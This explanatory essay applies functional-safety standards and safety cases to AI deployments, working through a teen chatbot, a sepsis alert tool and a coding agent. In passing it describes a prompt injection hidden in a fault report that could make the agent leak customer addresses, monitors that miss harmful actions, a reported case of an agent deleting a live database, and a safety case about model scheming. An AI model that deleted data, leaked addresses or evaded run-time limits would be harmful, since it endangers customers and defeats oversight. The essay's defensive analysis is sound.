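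Skipping the work doesn't automatically stop a project, but the programme manager must decide, on the record, whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment for accepting the risk. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), the standard gives little guidance on which safeguards suit which risk rating.

IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its four safety integrity levels. The figures below come from a glossary by the software company itemis.

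| Level | Function needed rarely: chance of dangerous failure each time | Function in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

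Suppose a boiler without protection would explode once in ten years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. An automatic cut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in level 2.

The draft of the standard's next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits claims for a single system to the best figures in the table. For a constantly running function, that limit is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Level 1 for the same kind of function would take only 300,000 hours, which 100 machines could run in about four months.

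### Why a language model can't easily earn a level

As itemis explains, these rates describe random hardware failures, not failures caused by mistakes in the specification or the software. For conventional software, the standard instead relies on how developers build it. IEC's draft accepts that developers generally can't quantify such failures, but lets them treat the target rate as achieved once they meet all the standard's requirements. Khlaaf doubts that this approach carries over to machine learning. Techniques such as formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a program, assume that developers can work out what software does from its design. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an engineer could analyse every line of code that runs a language model without finding out what insulin dose it will recommend.

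Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, raises three difficulties in testing neural networks: deciding what counts as a correct output, which inputs to evaluate and when verification is complete. An engineer can settle all three for a pressure valve, but even the first is hard for a reply to a grieving teenager, because clinicians often disagree about what a good reply would be.

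Engineers also depend on small changes in input producing small changes in output. If a scale is accurate at 70 and 71 kilograms, it is probably accurate at 70.5. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative models lack this stability because they are sensitive to context. A model that answers a question about an overdose correctly may therefore answer it badly when the user rephrases it.

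The draft standard covers two classes of AI software but provides no way for a third, which probably includes large language models, to achieve an integrity level. According to a note, the hardware running such software can still have an integrity level. A company could therefore truthfully advertise level 3 hardware even though the model running on it has none.

One approach is to assume that the model will fail. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, analysts who trace how failures combine into accidents typically set the probability of software failure to 1. For a language model, analysts would assume that it will eventually propose the harmful action, then ask what would stop that action from taking effect.

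ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) likewise distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. The conventional function is much easier to assure. For example, if a database rejects any command that would delete more than 100 records, an engineer can check that rule thoroughly without understanding the agent that sends the commands. Bellay and colleagues recommend a similar approach because safety engineers already use it to manage human errors, which they can't eliminate.

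A guard works only if it can recognise the danger. No simple rule identifies a reply that will deepen somebody's delusion, and learned filters are still unreliable. ReGuard's monitor, for example, approved 44% of the driving actions it should have blocked, while even level 1 allows a failure rate of at most 10%.

### Five questions for each hazard

A company first has to work out whether it needs control-style assurance. The sequence below combines criteria used in engineering, law and AI research. No standards body has adopted it.

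The company should ask the questions separately for each hazard, because an agent that can both delete records and leak them may need different safeguards against the two. It should begin by asking whether the system needs the dangerous function at all. Under the military standard, a hazard counts as eliminated only when it is no longer present, which training and warnings cannot achieve.

| Question | Answer that allows lighter means | Otherwise |
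|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the harm severe, if nobody intervenes? | No: use ordinary testing and handle complaints | Go to 2 |
| 2. Can somebody repair it before the person goes without something they need? | Yes: keep a tested backup or a fast refund, and monitor so that somebody notices in time | Go to 3 |
| 3. Can a person stop it in time? | Yes, and tests show it: require approval, or delay the action until someone has reviewed it | Go to 4 |
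| 4. Can the exchange lead there under realistic assumptions? | No: enforce those assumptions and watch the logs for exceptions | Go to 5 |
| 5. How often could that happen? | None: the frequency determines how reliable the safeguard must be | Enforce limits at run time |

Control-style assurance is necessary when severe harm is realistically possible and nobody can reliably stop it or repair it in time. An effective human reviewer changes which safeguards the interaction needs, but the interaction is still safety-critical.

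The more often an AI attempts a harmful action, the smaller the share of attempts its safeguard may miss. Suppose a bank's assistant would attempt 1,000 ruinous, irrecoverable transfers a year, and the bank will accept one such loss in ten years. A filter working alone may miss at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. If employees independently stop 95% of the attempts, 50 remain each year, and the filter may miss 1 in 500. Lighter measures such as employee checks can therefore reduce how reliable the filter has to be, as long as employees don't become less careful because they know the filter is there.

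A restriction in a company's terms should count as an answer to the fourth question only if the product enforces it.

### A general chatbot and distressed teenagers

Suppose a general chatbot has 5 million teenage users a week. It remembers earlier conversations, and employees wait until the next day to read the chats it flags. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users of all ages show signs of suicidal planning. If the same share of these teenagers do, that is 7,500 teenagers a week.

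The possible harm is death, which is severe and irreparable. A parent could intervene but may not know about the conversation, and an employee who reads it the next day will be too late for some teenagers. The fourth question needs no pessimistic assumptions, because conversations about suicide already appear in chatbot logs. With thousands of these conversations every week, even a rare failure would soon affect somebody. This deployment therefore needs limits that the company enforces at run time.

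The company can enforce some limits on the replies. The chatbot must never describe a method of suicide or discourage a teenager from telling an adult. If she mentions a suicide plan, it must ask whether she is in immediate danger and tell her how to reach help. Engineers can test how often the chatbot follows these rules. They can't show that following the rules keeps her alive, because she may ignore the advice and the chatbot can't see what she does next. The deployment needs control-style assurance, but nobody can currently provide it in full.

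The company can still narrow the deployment. In the replay tests, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm less often as the conversation history grew, so limiting the length of teenagers' conversations would keep the chatbot closer to the conditions the company tested. Turning off memory and romantic roleplay might make strong attachment less likely.

The result depends on whether a trained adult can reach the teenager in time. Suppose a school offers the chatbot only while a counsellor is on duty who can reach any classroom within five minutes of an alert. If tests show that she usually arrives in time, the chatbot's main safety task is to raise the alert. The school can use staged conversations to measure how often it does so, which is much easier than proving that every reply is safe.

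### A sepsis alert tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts early. Suppose a hospital's AI tool reads patients' records and alerts a nurse when it predicts sepsis. It can't order treatment, and nurses still examine every patient on their usual rounds.

A missed case of sepsis can be fatal and nobody can undo the harm, so the first two questions have the same answers as for the chatbot. The answer to the third differs because a nurse may notice the sepsis herself.

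Suppose 200 patients develop sepsis in a year, and nurses without the tool recognise 80% of cases in time and miss 40. The tool detects 70% of cases and misses 60. If the nurses recognise 80% of those 60, only 12 patients go without timely treatment. This assumes that the cases the tool misses are no harder for nurses to spot, which the hospital would need to check.

If managers cut the number of rounds because they have the tool, and the nurses recognise only a quarter of the cases it misses, the tool and the nurses together miss 45 cases. That is more than the nurses missed without the tool, although the software hasn't changed.

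The sepsis tool's index on the military standard's scale depends on whether nurses still look for sepsis when the tool gives no alert. If they do, the tool is an additional source of information and its index is 3. If they have come to depend on it, a missing alert can itself allow a death, and the index is 1.

While the rounds continue, the hospital can rely on lighter assurance. It should compare the alerts with later diagnoses, test whether nurses respond and make it obvious when the tool isn't working. Filtering the tool's alerts wouldn't prevent missed cases, because a filter can only check alerts the tool raises, and the danger here is that it raises none.

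If nurses do depend on the tool, the hospital needs a separate safeguard that works without it. For example, conventional software could alert a nurse whenever a patient's blood pressure falls below a set level, whatever the AI predicts. Engineers could assign an integrity level to that function, but it would miss patients whose blood pressure is still normal. Restoring the rounds might be cheaper and would catch some of these patients.

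### A coding agent with a customer database

Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent fix bugs in its software. The agent can connect to the internet and run any command on the live database, which holds the names, home addresses and orders of 200,000 customers.

If the agent deletes the database, the shop can restore last night's copy and reconstruct the day's orders from payment records. Customers may wait longer for their parcels, but nobody loses anything they can't do without. The shop therefore needs a backup that the agent can't reach, and somebody has to test that restoring it works.

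A leak is much more serious. One customer is hiding from a violent former husband, and if the agent publishes her address, the shop can't undo the leak once he has seen it. Nobody could interrupt a transfer that takes a second. A person could approve each command in advance, but approving 500 commands a day at a minute each would take more than eight hours. A leak is also realistic, because somebody could hide malicious instructions in a fault report that the agent reads. The shop should count attempted leaks, but a single successful one could get the customer killed.

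The shop therefore needs to prevent the leak by enforcing limits at run time, which it can do with ordinary software. It can configure the database to withhold all addresses from the agent and add a network rule that blocks connections to outside computers. Stopping the agent is a reliable fallback because the shop can usually tolerate leaving a fault unfixed until Monday. As evidence, the shop would need tests showing that both limits hold whatever the agent tries, including attempts to change its own permissions.

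The result depends on what the records contain. If they held only product codes and prices, a leak would embarrass the shop but wouldn't endanger anyone, and backups and monitoring would be enough. The shop can create the same situation by giving the agent a copy of the database with invented customers, and it should do this first if the agent can find the faults without real data.

### When there is no reliable fallback

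The theorem behind safety filters assumes that the system starts in a situation from which its fallback can recover. Without a working fallback, a better monitor only gives earlier warning of harm the system can't prevent.

A company can restrict the system to situations where a fallback exists, add people who can provide one, or withhold the system. The shop can restrict its agent, and the school can add a counsellor. But when a teenager is home alone at night, the chatbot and its maker may have no response that reliably keeps her safe.

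Withholding the chatbot from teenagers would prevent any deaths it causes. It might also take away the only thing some of them would confide in, or send them to a less careful competitor. This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on whether the chatbot helps more teenagers than it harms, and researchers don't yet have the comparisons to find out.

A reasonable default is to withhold the dangerous function and keep the rest of the product. A chatbot could help a 14-year-old with algebra and give emergency advice if she says she has taken an overdose, but not act as her companion. The company would have to produce evidence that companionship is safe before adding it, so critics wouldn't have to prove harm to get it removed.

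Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli point out that safety science has no universal standard for this, and that the decision involves value judgements. The company's engineers can estimate how many teenagers might be harmed, but that gives them no special authority to decide that the benefits to others justify that harm.

### What a safety case adds

Answering the five questions shows what kind of protection a deployment needs, and a safety case is an argument that the deployment has it. IEC's draft mentions a safety case with "clear, comprehensive and defensible" arguments as one way to show that a system meets the standard.

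For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it can't disclose a customer's address to anyone outside the shop. The argument would be that the agent never receives the addresses and has no outside connection. The evidence would include the permission settings, a record of who can change them, and the network tests.

Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate. A reviewer might notice that the agent writes code that the shop publishes on its website. If the agent reads an error log containing a customer's address, it could copy the address into that code without querying the database or connecting to an outside computer. The claim would then be false even though the network tests all passed.

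A safety case also forces a company to state what it is talking about. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found several gaps of this kind:

- It was unclear whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.
- The case didn't specify whether its claims covered just the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails.
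- It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a small team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It didn't classify how critical the system was, so reviewers couldn't tell whether the evidence was strong enough for the danger.

The reviewers nevertheless considered DeepMind's argument more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They could identify its gaps because DeepMind had published it.

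A well-written case can still be wrong, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass and may stop looking for problems once the argument seems convincing. Review also takes time. Six people spent about a day a week on this one for three months. That would be excessive for a menu planner, but it is a small effort for a system that millions of people use.

### Who decides the rating?

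A developer that rates its own system has an interest in a low rating, because that means less testing and an earlier launch. But the developer also knows the system best, so excluding it from the rating process would make mistakes more likely.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that outsiders rate a system's criticality themselves and compare their rating with the developer's. They did this using the factors that car makers use, and concluded that the criticality was probably high because the harm would be severe, exposure could be high if Google used the model widely, and it was uncertain whether people could keep control.

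The outsiders should choose their rating before they see the developer's, so that it doesn't sway them. If the ratings differ, the higher one could stand until somebody resolves the disagreement. If each rater underrates 20% of dangerous systems, and their mistakes are independent, both would underrate only 4%. But if each also overrates 20% of harmless systems, 36% would get too high a rating from at least one of them, and their developers would do unnecessary work. The extra work is justified when the alternative is a preventable death, but probably not for a recipe assistant.

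Independent review is hard to arrange. A reviewer paid by the developer may hope for more work, and one who relies on the developer for information may never see what reflects badly on the system. The new edition of IEC 61508 would set minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a system.

The Department of Defense divides the work differently. An official with the authority to accept a risk must do so before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is high or serious, a user representative of equivalent rank must also formally agree.

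A hospital could copy this arrangement for its sepsis tool. The developer would report how often the tool misses cases, and the hospital would rate the use, because only the hospital knows whether the nurses have cut their rounds. A patient representative would have to agree before the tool went live. A consumer chatbot has no institution like the hospital between the developer and the user, so a regulator or an independent reviewer would have to rate the use instead.

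### When to reopen the decision

A rating can become wrong without anyone changing the software, as when the nurses cut their rounds. Under the military standard, programme offices must watch for changes in users, interfaces, hardware, software and missions, as well as new data on accidents. If a known hazard turns out to be worse than they thought, an official has to formally accept the new risk.

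For AI systems, these events should reopen the decision:

- *A death, a grave injury or a near miss that the system may plausibly have contributed to.* The company shouldn't wait for proof of causation, which may never come.
- *An accident with a similar system elsewhere.* After Replit's agent deleted a live database, every company that gave a coding agent the same access had a reason to check its own backups.
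- *A new ability.* If the shop's agent gains an email account, blocking its other outside connections no longer prevents a leak.
- *New users or uses.* The logs may show that 12-year-olds have started using a chatbot that the developer tested with adults.
- *A weaker human safeguard.* A hospital should look again if staff have less time for each alert, or if tests show that they miss more cases.
- *A new model.* Even an update that improves the average reply can make some replies worse, so the company should repeat the tests that its safety case relies on.

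A filter can also give early warning. If it normally blocks 10 actions a week and suddenly blocks 50, something has changed in the agent, the users or the filter, even if nobody has been hurt. A sudden fall to zero should also be investigated, because the filter may have stopped working.

The safety case should also have an expiry date, since some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted a limit on how long it stayed valid because it rested on the claim that the model lacked certain abilities. Some of those abilities make AI products more useful, so the developer was likely to be working to improve them. The reviewers also asked for the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

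Reopening a decision can also lead to a lower rating. If two years of records show that the school's counsellor reaches nearly every student in time, the school might reasonably relax some of the chatbot's other limits. It should relax them one at a time, so that if alerts increase, it knows which change to reverse.
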